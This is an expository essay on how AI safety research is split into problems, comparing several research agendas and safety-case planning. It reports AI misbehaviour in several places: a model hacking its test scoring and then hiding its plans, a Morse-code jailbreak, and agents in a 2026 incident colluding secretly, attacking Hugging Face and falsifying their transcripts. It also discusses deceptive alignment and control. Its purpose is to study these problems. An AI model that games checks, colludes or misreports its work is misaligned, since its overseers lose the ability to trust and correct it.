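# Dividing AI safety into research problems, and whether attention and funding match their importance

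## What has to be divided, and who does the work

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It covers systems already in use, such as chatbots and the software agents that write code or operate computers with little supervision, and the more capable systems that companies hope to build. Some of the work concerns law and policy. The technical work concerns the systems themselves, and most of it addresses four questions. How do people specify what they want from a system? How do they train the system to do it? How can they know that it does? And what do they do if it does not?

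The order follows ordinary safety engineering, where an engineer writes a specification, builds to it, checks the result and monitors it afterwards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same division for a list of priorities put to more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), keeps the main headings. According to the summary in *Kavli Affiliate* (2026), a listing of preprints, it adds a focus on autonomous agents and on how well society can absorb disruption.

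### The four questions

Specifying what a system should do is hard because training needs a target that a computer can score, and that target is seldom quite what people want. Language models are often trained on human judgements of their outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For example, a person picks the better of two replies, and training makes replies of that kind more likely. But people may approve of a bad reply. *The Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that chatbots trained for approval can learn to pander to a user's opinions. It also cites a system that found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained the model to avoid such plans, it learned to obscure them.

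Even if developers tell a system the right thing to do, training may produce one that pursues something else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes this failure from telling the system the wrong thing to do. A model can behave well on every training example and badly in a situation the examples did not cover. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, requires avoiding both failures. For example, an aligned coding agent told to make a program pass its tests fixes the program rather than changing the tests.

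Developers check whether a system does what it should mainly through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might send a model a thousand harmful requests and count the refusals. The count covers only the requests that the evaluator thought of. *The Singapore Consensus* reports that one system gave out bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, and that researchers discovered this only after the system's release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may also miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

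Two other lines of research aim to overcome these limits. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model. For example, they search for internal signals that differ when the model writes something false. Scalable oversight researchers develop ways to supervise AI work that humans cannot check unaided. In one method, two AI systems argue for and against the correctness of a long proof, and a person judges the exchange.

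The last question assumes that something has gone wrong, or will. Engineers can filter a model's outputs, log its actions, restrict what it can reach and shut it down. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also describes a more pessimistic research programme called control. Control researchers assume that a model is misaligned and actively working against its safeguards, and ask whether people can still get useful work out of it without sabotage.

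Every part of this gets harder as systems become more capable. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would outdo the best specialists in fields as different as law, chemistry and software design, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify.

Researchers differ over how far ahead to aim. Incremental methods improve the alignment of current and next-generation models. One example is another round of RLHF to make a chatbot flatter its users less. Arb Research puts this kind of work at more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) "in some sense", where two people working half time count as one FTE. It also lists the work's assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Indefinitely scalable methods would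 keep working however capable the system became. One example would be a training procedure with a proof of honesty that held for a model of any size. No such method was close when *The Singapore Consensus* appeared, as formal techniques could not yet give strong assurances about how leading models behave.

### Why nobody can attack them whole

Research on a disease can begin with patients and an agreed notion of recovery. The four questions offer neither.

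Researchers disagree about what would count as success. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that are all called alignment. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its users or developers want. Under Social Judiciousness, it must not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under Takeover Avoidance, it must not optimise for undesirable effects in the world, and the concern is a highly competent system that hides its objective until nobody can interfere. These ideals can conflict. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object unless the training comes with specific countermeasures, because it also makes the model more competent.

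In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values, which people do not have, and that any version one can pin down is unsolvable. If he is right, a research plan that aims for a finished proof of alignment cannot be completed. The argument does less damage to smaller questions, such as whether a monitor catches a given kind of sabotage nine times out of ten, which can be answered whatever "human values" turn out to mean. Großmann also suggests that much of the harm may come from interactions among many people and many systems. This is a bigger difficulty for anyone dividing up the field, because a list of desirable properties of single models would leave that harm out.

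The systems of most concern also do not exist yet, so researchers work on stand-ins. Some build "model organisms", simplified models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, and then test whether safety methods find the flaw. Researchers still have to assume that the results will hold for the real systems. This is uncertain because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues, the more capable a system is, the less its makers can predict its particular actions. Its example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could expect it to win without knowing which moves it would play.

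Engineers usually learn from failures, but some AI failures might allow no second attempt. *The Singapore Consensus* describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". In 2025, experts broadly agreed that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, but disagreed widely about the next several years. Early countermeasures may prove unnecessary or useless, but by the time there is clear evidence of the danger, countermeasures may be impossible.

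The practical response is to divide the larger question into subproblems, each stated so that someone can work on it without solving the rest. A good example is whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers can study this on existing models, without a theory of human values.

### Who does the work

AI companies employ safety researchers and control access to the most capable models. Arb Research estimated that safety teams make up under 5 per cent of staff at each of five large companies. Some companies publish a research agenda, which lists problems and explains why solving them would make AI safer. Google DeepMind's is called *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*; Arb Research found no public equivalent from OpenAI. Universities such as Berkeley, MIT and Tsinghua have safety research groups, and non-profits such as Redwood Research study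 safeguards and investigate failures. The governments of Britain, Singapore, Japan and Korea have set up institutes, and the British one also funds outside research. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, make grants. Investors supply the AI companies' capital and have a strong interest in what those companies sell. Anthropic's stock-market flotation on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

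Most of these actors are connected. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's review, in which it also appears as a funder. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter by Hiscott and Hendrycks, led a public statement against Anthropic the day before the flotation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on an incident at OpenAI, discloses that METR, a non-profit evaluator, took no payment from the company but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Kumari notes that much testing stays inside the companies. Estimates of the amount and quality of safety research therefore often come from people with a stake in the answer.

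### AI systems in 2026

The incident that METR investigated began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores agents on breaking into test software through a stated weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found a channel through which they could leave one another messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI technology. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

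The episode touches all four questions. The agents pursued a passing score, while the developers wanted to know whether the agents could do the tasks. METR wants independent investigators to establish, after incidents of this kind, whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The records were also unreliable. Agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found falsified passages, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. On containment, The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that agents had been getting through other systems for two months before anyone realised.

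METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at a single week. They had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which METR's chief scientist called "very credulous" towards the reasoning in the transcripts. Still, one finding is directly relevant to Großmann's worry about interactions. The agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A safety plan that only tested single agents would not have covered this behavior. People were able to stop the failure METR studied and examine it afterwards, so it offers little guidance on failures where that is impossible.

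Capabilities kept rising through the autumn. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing a 24 November Axios report, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that, according to staff, surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research and proved harder to control in internal tests. It also reports that a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from a research version of Claude, and that the communities around Lean, a proof-checking program, said they had formally verified it. No program can check a model's conduct in that way. Both companies have delayed some training or releases on safety grounds, without halting releases in general, and on 30 November their leaders separately called for tighter rules, as Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI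 Safety Rules*.

### The tasks in order

Anyone who plans, funds or judges this research first has to choose a rule for dividing a large question into parts. They then have to specify each subproblem closely enough that a stranger could start on it and know when it was finished. Next, they have to check whether solving all the parts would answer the original question. One tool for this check is the safety case sketch, an incomplete structured argument that a system is safe, with the missing steps marked as open problems. For example, a sketch might include the claim that a monitor will catch any sabotage, with the monitor's reliability still to be shown.

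AI safety has to be divided into research problems before it makes sense to count the attention, people and money each one receives. People are counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The most reliable unit for money is the itemised grant, a single recorded award to a named recipient, such as $300,000 to a particular laboratory. This excludes pledges and funders' annual totals.

The last task is to judge whether the effort is well spread and whether the total is large enough. That depends on each problem's tractability and neglectedness as well as its size. Tractability is how much progress a given increase in effort would bring. Two more engineers might repair a benchmark's faulty tasks within weeks but make no progress on determining what goals a model has. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives. *The Singapore Consensus* gives a possible example, model organisms,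 which one survey found to be underrepresented despite their importance.

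## Choosing a rule for dividing the problem

Since 2014, researchers have used at least five rules to divide AI safety into research problems. They started with much the same worries but produced different lists, because each rule draws the boundaries in different places. The choice of rule has lasting effects, since people keep using the resulting headings to hire researchers and to fund and count research.

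### Simplify the task and see what is left

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote an early agenda on superintelligence by simplifying the problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) begins with three challenges: building an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that reliably pursues the goals people give it, stating beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. These challenges were too large to start on directly, so MIRI asked what people would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler, for example if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal.

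Suppose a programmer's only goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and control of some robotic factories and laboratories, and does not mind what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. What program should they write?

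Programmers know part of the answer. If an indestructible box gave out a score, a computer of that size could find high-scoring actions by brute force. It would treat every possible program, up to some limit of complexity, as a guess about how the box works. It would discard guesses that conflicted with its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones that remained, and take the actions they predicted would score highest. It would never have to examine how a guess worked internally, as long as the guess predicted scores.

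Because diamond does not come with a score, the machine would have to measure the diamond in each predicted future, but the brute-force method produces only predictions whose contents it cannot examine. The programmer could instead give the machine a score whenever a camera recorded a new diamond, but the machine might then score highest by tampering with the camera. Soares and Fallenstein argue that punishing such tampering would only give the machine a reason to deceive its programmers until it had a decisive advantage over them.

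Even a guess that the machine could read might describe the world in the wrong terms. The programmer defined diamond by its atoms. If the machine then learns quantum physics, it has to find diamond again in a model that no longer treats atoms as basic. Soares and Fallenstein call the problem of finding a goal's concepts in a model built from different concepts ontology identification. Researchers can work on it without a superintelligence or a theory of human values. The same procedure yields other problems. For example, the standard theory of brute-force learning treats the learner as separate from its surroundings, and nobody could yet state the learning problem for a machine that is part of the world it is learning about.

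Soares and Fallenstein then keep only the problems that allow progress now, that few others work on, that matter for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI system. They consider program verification crucial but leave it out because an active community already studies it. They keep the design of error-tolerant agents because programmers could not trust a machine to remove its own reasons for deceiving them.

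The result is six topics: realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty (reasoning well without being able to deduce everything), "Vingean reflection" (reasoning reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself), error tolerance and value learning. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each. In 2016 MIRI renamed the agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel.

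MIRI acknowledges that the disputed step is the claim that this procedure finds problems whose solutions will help whatever kind of AI people eventually build. The main precedent for this claim is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play it perfectly, given enough computing power, by searching the tree of possible games. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion 46 years later, never searched the whole tree, but its programmers needed the idea of a game tree to build it.

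The precedent shows that a solution in principle can help with a solution in practice, but not that it has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein concede that applications have often preceded theory, and MIRI grants in its essay that neural-network researchers could probably have gone quite far without a formal understanding of probability. They reply that trial and error is too dangerous here because testing can miss what a powerful search will find. They cite a 2002 experiment in which a program evolved a circuit that was supposed to generate an oscillating signal. The circuit turned out to be a makeshift radio picking up a signal from a nearby computer. A test on a simulated circuit board would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves.

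This rule tends to miss the difficulties it removes to simplify the problem. The diamond example leaves out flawed training data and overworked reviewers, though both matter to anyone training a model today. The rule also leaves out politics. MIRI recruited mathematicians and computer scientists, and said that persuading people to build the right system was important work for others. It has since turned towards policy and outreach itself, judging by a reader's comment on its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

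### Restate the worry as a fault in machine learning

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. They kept the methods of the day and looked for ways they could go wrong. They covered accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does unexpected harm, and left privacy, fairness, economics and military uses to others. They also avoided scenarios about superintelligent agents, which they thought invited imprecise speculation and weren't needed for a productive discussion of accidents.

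They sort accidents by where in the process something went wrong, and illustrate each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. The objective may leave out part of the world, so a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. The objective may also have an easy solution that defeats its purpose, which they call reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

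An early form of the scalable oversight problem arises when the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically check often whether the system is meeting it. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it couldn't ask about every object it picks up.

In the remaining cases the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. One problem is safe exploration. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Another is distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from those of training, so what the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

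Stating the problems this way makes bad answers easy to spot. A natural remedy for side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, by subtracting from its reward the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the office's current state $s_i$ and its initial state $s_0$. Amodei and colleagues point out that this robot would resist all change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the office with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful too, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Both versions also depend on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count either as constant or as constantly changing. Anyone can find these faults with pencil and paper, but it is much harder to find the faults in a proposal for loading human values into a machine.

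The drawback is that the list covers only accidents in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and supervised learning (training on labelled examples). The office robot example leaves out people who want the robot to do harm and other parties with robots of their own.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) widened the list. Two of its four authors had also co-written the 2016 paper. It sorts problems by what people can do about a hazard. Robustness research makes models withstand the hazard, monitoring helps people notice it, alignment steers the model towards the right objective, and systemic safety makes the model's surroundings less dangerous. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that questions about monitoring and systemic effects gave "safety" a wider scope than it had in 2016.

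Hendrycks and colleagues include threats from malicious actors, such as an attacker who tampers with a building's facial-recognition system so that it lets in someone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They also include the setting in which AI systems operate. Their work on systemic safety covers using machine learning to repair insecure software and to help institutions forecast events. They concentrate on problems that would make more capable models less safe or that look likely to get harder within the decade, which leaves out faults that better models will remove without safety research.

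The wider list has more overlaps. One of its alignment problems is proxy gaming, where a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want. In a boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Hendrycks and colleagues draw remedies from their other headings, robustness and monitoring. A learned scoring model has to be robust against an agent that searches for its errors, and a monitor could help catch an agent that deceives the people who approve its work. A grant for such a monitor could be counted under either monitoring or alignment. The list is also deliberately limited to technical problems. Hendrycks and colleagues regard policy and governance as integral to safe deployment, but they write for machine-learning researchers and keep to empirical work.

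### Find where the error enters

Alignment can fail because the instruction is wrong or because training goes astray. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction strictly in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and used it as a rule for dividing alignment.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" considers the case where training produces a model that itself searches for good plans. The training process searches through possible models for one that scores well on a measure the developers chose, called the base objective. The resulting model searches through possible actions for ones that score well on its own measure, called the mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below". No programmer wrote the mesa-objective; training selected it because a model pursuing it scored well on the base objective.

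Errors can enter at two points. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The developers reward it for reaching a door:

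$O_{\text{base}}$ = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

But every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so another objective fits the training equally well:

$O_{\text{alt}}$ = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the door or to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it is as skilful as before but is pursuing the wrong goal. The developers could not have prevented this with a better reward, because the reward was correct. They would have needed different training mazes, or a way to see what the agent had learned to look for.

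This matters for planning because someone who improves the human judgements used in RLHF might solve outer alignment completely and still leave the inner problem unsolved. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which the model learns what the base objective is and scores well on it only to achieve some other goal. More training examples of the same kind would not expose such a model, because it would do well on them.

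However, the rule depends on whether a model is an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally, and behaviour alone does not settle this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and image classifiers generally do not search either. A model that does not search has no inner alignment problem in the strict sense, though a classifier can still fail on unfamiliar images. If developers could reliably prevent such searches from arising, they might not need to solve the inner problem. The rule therefore raises the further research question of when training produces optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions "very poorly understood".

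Because the scheme starts from what the programmers intend, it also leaves out cases where programmers intend harm, or where systems that each work as intended cause harm by interacting. If Großmann is right that people lack stable and identifiable intentions, nobody can say exactly how wide the outer gap is.

### Ask who or what is at fault

An AI company has to guard against criminals as well as its own models, and may prefer to divide the work by the source of the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) does this for Google DeepMind. The paper uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity.

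They distinguish four sources of risk:

- Misuse, where a user sets the system to do harm against the developer's intent, for example by attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, where the system does not know that it will do harm. An agent running a power grid might overload a line without being aware that the line needs maintenance.
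- Structural risks, where harm arises among several people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The grouping separates hostile people from hostile systems because they call for different defences. Against misuse, developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, they restrict access, protect the trained model from theft and have testers try to get past the safeguards. Against misalignment, they try to train a model that pursues the right goals. In case this fails, they also limit the model's permissions and monitor it closely, as they would an employee they do not trust.

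Misalignment is still too large to work on as one problem, so Shah and colleagues divide it again by where the error enters. In specification gaming, the reward or the training data was flawed. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learned an unintended goal that fitted the training data. This distinction resembles the one between outer and inner alignment, but does not require the model to carry out an internal search. Real cases do not fit neatly into one category. In one experiment they cite, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80 per cent of the time. The cause may have been raters who rewarded agreement, or a part of the model that infers the user's opinion and adjusts the verdict to match. It may well have been both, since the first could have produced the second.

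Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers. They leave aside mistakes because they expect ordinary testing and gradual release to handle most of them. They also leave aside structural risks because they think these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply.

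Their assumptions narrow the list further. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and expect capabilities to rise without large jumps for a given increase in effort. They therefore favour methods that fit current training and that a company could apply at short notice. They leave new risks from superintelligence for future work and mention agent foundations only as a worthwhile longer-term bet. The remaining methods are mostly incremental, although some are for supervising systems that outperform their overseers.

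The boundaries between the areas also cause problems. The definitions of misuse and misalignment both refer to what the developer intends, so harm that the developer intended would count as neither. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are also hard to classify. They acted against OpenAI's intentions, which suggests misalignment, but what they achieved by cooperating is closer to a structural risk.

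A remedy for one risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do damage. They maintain that alignment need not have this effect in principle, and recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance to reduce the danger. If they are right, a company should be wary of assigning misalignment and misuse to separate teams, because each team could meet its own targets while the overall risk rose.

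### Follow the system from design to use

*The Singapore Consensus* sorts technical research on general-purpose AI by the stage at which people need it, and excludes policy research. Its three areas are risk assessment, which informs decisions about building and releasing a system; development; and control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. Control in this sense is broader than the research programme of the same name.

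Development follows the steps of safety engineering, which include both verification and validation. Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what people need. If a developer's specification rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users, a chatbot that flatters them would pass verification but fail validation, because users didn't need flattery.

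The area called control extends well beyond single models. Its first part covers filters, logs and off-switches. Other parts cover the wider ecosystem (for example, marking AI-generated images or confirming the identity of an agent that visits a website) and society's ability to withstand disruption. The area therefore covers some of the harms from interaction that worry Großmann.

The list also divides some work by criteria other than stage. Control has a separate heading for systems that may actively resist it. Under development, one heading divides the work by which property of a system to remove. The idea is that the hardest systems to control combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence.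 Both are easy to control, so researchers can aim for systems that lack at least one of the three properties.

The document also marks some research as an "area of mutual interest", which rival companies or countries would lose little by sharing. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share safety information. Examples in AI include risk thresholds and records of serious incidents. A government that wanted to cooperate with a rival could start with these areas and ignore the stages.

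Dividing AI safety by stages tends to split up any problem that lasts from design to use. For example, the question of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer comes up under both verification and monitoring. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to different stages, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system. These overlaps, some of which the document acknowledges, do little harm in a survey but matter more in a staffing plan, because a laboratory could have people at every stage and still have nobody who followed deception from training through to use.

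### Lists without a single rule

*The Singapore Consensus* is organised by the three areas, but its contents did not come from them. A committee of eight drafted the document from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier frameworks, including Anthropic's 2025 recommended research directions and work by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute does its own planning by working backwards from a claim that a system is safe. The committee sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it over several rounds.

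Arb Research's review starts from existing research programmes, and records what each one assumes and roughly how many people work on it. Google DeepMind's plan also partly starts from existing work. Shah and colleagues chose the research areas they judged most important for a leading AI company, and gave priority to those that already had empirical support.

Compiled lists can include a problem that none of the rules would have produced, and people who disagree about theory can still agree on the entries. The conference brought together researchers from competing companies and countries, who would probably not have adopted MIRI's question or Hubinger's definitions as a common starting point.

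The disadvantage is that nobody can tell when such a list is complete. Someone can ask MIRI's question again next year to see whether anything new turns up, but can extend a compiled list only by consulting more people. A list of existing programmes is especially limited for a funder because it leaves out problems that nobody works on, which may be the ones the funder most wants to find.

### One question in every scheme

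The schemes are easiest to compare on the question of how we know an answer is honest when no human can check it. Suppose an AI system examines a million lines of code that control a power grid and reports finding no fault that could cause a blackout. No human could read the code in the time available.

*The Singapore Consensus* calls a system dishonest if it states something it assesses to be false, and incompetent if it states something false that it assesses to be true, so an honest report can still be wrong. The table shows the form the question takes in each scheme. Only MIRI says whom it recruits, so the other entries in the last column are inferences from the methods each work proposes.

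| Rule | Work | What the question becomes | Who would work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the task | Soares and Fallenstein | With unlimited computing power, how could one find "a fault in this software" inside the machine's model of the world? | Mathematicians and computer scientists |
| Restate as a fault in machine learning | Amodei and colleagues | How can training rely on a check that is too expensive to run often? | Reinforcement-learning researchers |
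| Restate as a fault in machine learning, wider list | Hendrycks and colleagues | How can people detect a model that asserts what it does not believe? | Machine-learning researchers who build tests and detectors |
| Find where the error enters | Hubinger and colleagues | Did training reward true reports, and did the model learn to aim at the truth? | Designers of training objectives; researchers who study what models learn |
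| Ask who or what is at fault | Shah and colleagues | How can AI systems help a human judge to see why the model gave its answer? | Oversight and monitoring teams at an AI company |
| Follow the system from design to use | *The Singapore Consensus* | How can developers train for honesty, find what the model assesses to be true, and supervise a system more capable than its overseers? | Model trainers; interpretability researchers; scalable oversight researchers |

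Amodei and colleagues see the difficulty as the amount of expert time that checking takes. A developer might have experts spend weeks checking whether a report is true, but only for one report in a thousand. Training would then have to generalize from that report to the other 999.

Hubinger's distinction helps explain how this might fail. Reviewers can check reports on short programs, so a model that reports the truth and a model that reports whatever a reviewer would conclude earn the same reward there, just as seeking doors and seeking red things did in the maze. The two models' reports differ on the power-grid software, where the reviewer has little evidence besides the report.

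Hendrycks and colleagues classify honesty as part of monitoring because people can supervise a model better if its statements reflect what it has concluded. They suggest, among other things, checking for inconsistency. A model that explains the same answer differently each time someone asks, as language models did in 2021, cannot believe all of its explanations. This test would catch a careless model more easily than a consistently deceptive one.

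The question fits best in the scheme of Shah and colleagues, whose example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. They propose "amplified oversight", which includes having two copies of a model argue before a human judge. The aim is for the judge to reach as good a verdict as they would if they understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think about them. In our example, the second copy would search the software for a fault that the first had failed to report, and the judge would only have to look at the lines it pointed to.

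Even here, classifying the failure requires knowing what the system knew, which is most of the original question. If the report is false, the failure is misalignment if the system knew that, and otherwise a mistake, which Shah and colleagues leave aside. Their broad definition of knowledge helps a little. A system can count as knowing something it cannot put into words if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal signals, to detect it. Applying that definition in such a case still requires someone to build the probe.

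The three headings in *The Singapore Consensus* depend on one another in a similar way. Without insight into what a model assesses to be true, researchers have no working definition of honesty to train for, so work on honesty partly depends on progress in interpretability. The document also cautions that debate between AI systems might not scale to superhuman ones, so scalable oversight may not be enough by itself.

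These differences affect any later count of research effort. For example, a grant to train pairs of models to expose each other's false statements would go under misalignment in Shah and colleagues' division. In the 2021 list, it could go under monitoring, as research on honesty, or under alignment, where Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an adversarial search for the truth as a remedy for proxy gaming. In *The Singapore Consensus*, it counts as control research. Two people could correctly add up the same grants and report different totals for alignment.

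A planner can still make use of the disagreement by applying one rule within another. For example, a company that divides its work by source of risk could then divide its misalignment work by stage, listing who specifies what an honest report is, who trains the model to give one, who verifies that it does, and who monitors it after release. If four people are working on training and nobody is assigned to monitoring, the company can see the gap before it hires a fifth.

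## Working backwards from a claim that a system is safe

A company that sorts its staff by risk and by stage can spot an empty post, but it still does not know whether filling every post would make its systems safe. The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, starts from the claim that a system is safe and works backwards. Its alignment team set out the procedure in May 2025:

1. Take a proposed method for aligning an AI system.
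2. Write out the argument that a system trained this way is safe in a particular setting.
3. Mark every step that nobody can yet support. The result is a safety case sketch.
4. Restate each gap as a problem in an existing discipline, such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require.
5. Find people in that discipline who do not work on alignment, and fund them to work on the problem.

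The team's reason is that areas of alignment research depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. Researchers therefore tend to pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and may neglect others that matter just as much.

Engineers in safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before AI researchers did, and they use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have borrowed the term but not this practice, because their safety cases have mostly tried to justify a system after it was developed. The objection applies less to a sketch of a safety case that helps people plan research before the system exists.

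The institute's main example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides the top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence, such as a proof or an experiment. It also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Its diagram has blank boxes where evidence is missing.

### Training by debate

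The sketch describes a hypothetical AI agent, slightly better than humans, that does research inside an AI company. Staff send it a question, and it works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection. It returns something like a research paper, which would have taken people one or two weeks, and staff then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system discusses ideas with the researchers but cannot run code. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

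The company trains the agent by debate, a form of scalable oversight. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a change to a large program. One AI debater writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version. A human judge only has to check a version number, and the verdict determines both debaters' rewards.

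The debaters follow only one of a great many lines of argument. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good, although it covers a tiny fraction of the possible moves.

They want the agent to learn honesty, which they define as giving correct answers. This is stricter than the definition in *The Singapore Consensus*, under which an honest system can be wrong. UK AISI lists finding a better formal definition as an open problem, partly because a weaker target might be easier to reach.

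Tests cannot cover every dangerous case, and proving that the finished model always behaves well seems too hard. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes a way to combine proof with experiment. Theorists prove that the debaters will be honest once they play the game as well as they can, and experimenters collect evidence that training has made them play that well.

A developer would then have to defend four claims: that the system has learned the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the system's behaviour stays similar in deployment, and that being right most of the time is enough.

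### Learning the game

The debaters have learned the game well if they are close to an equilibrium, where neither could expect to win noticeably more by changing its strategy. If they are not close to one, a proof about the equilibrium does not apply to their behavior.

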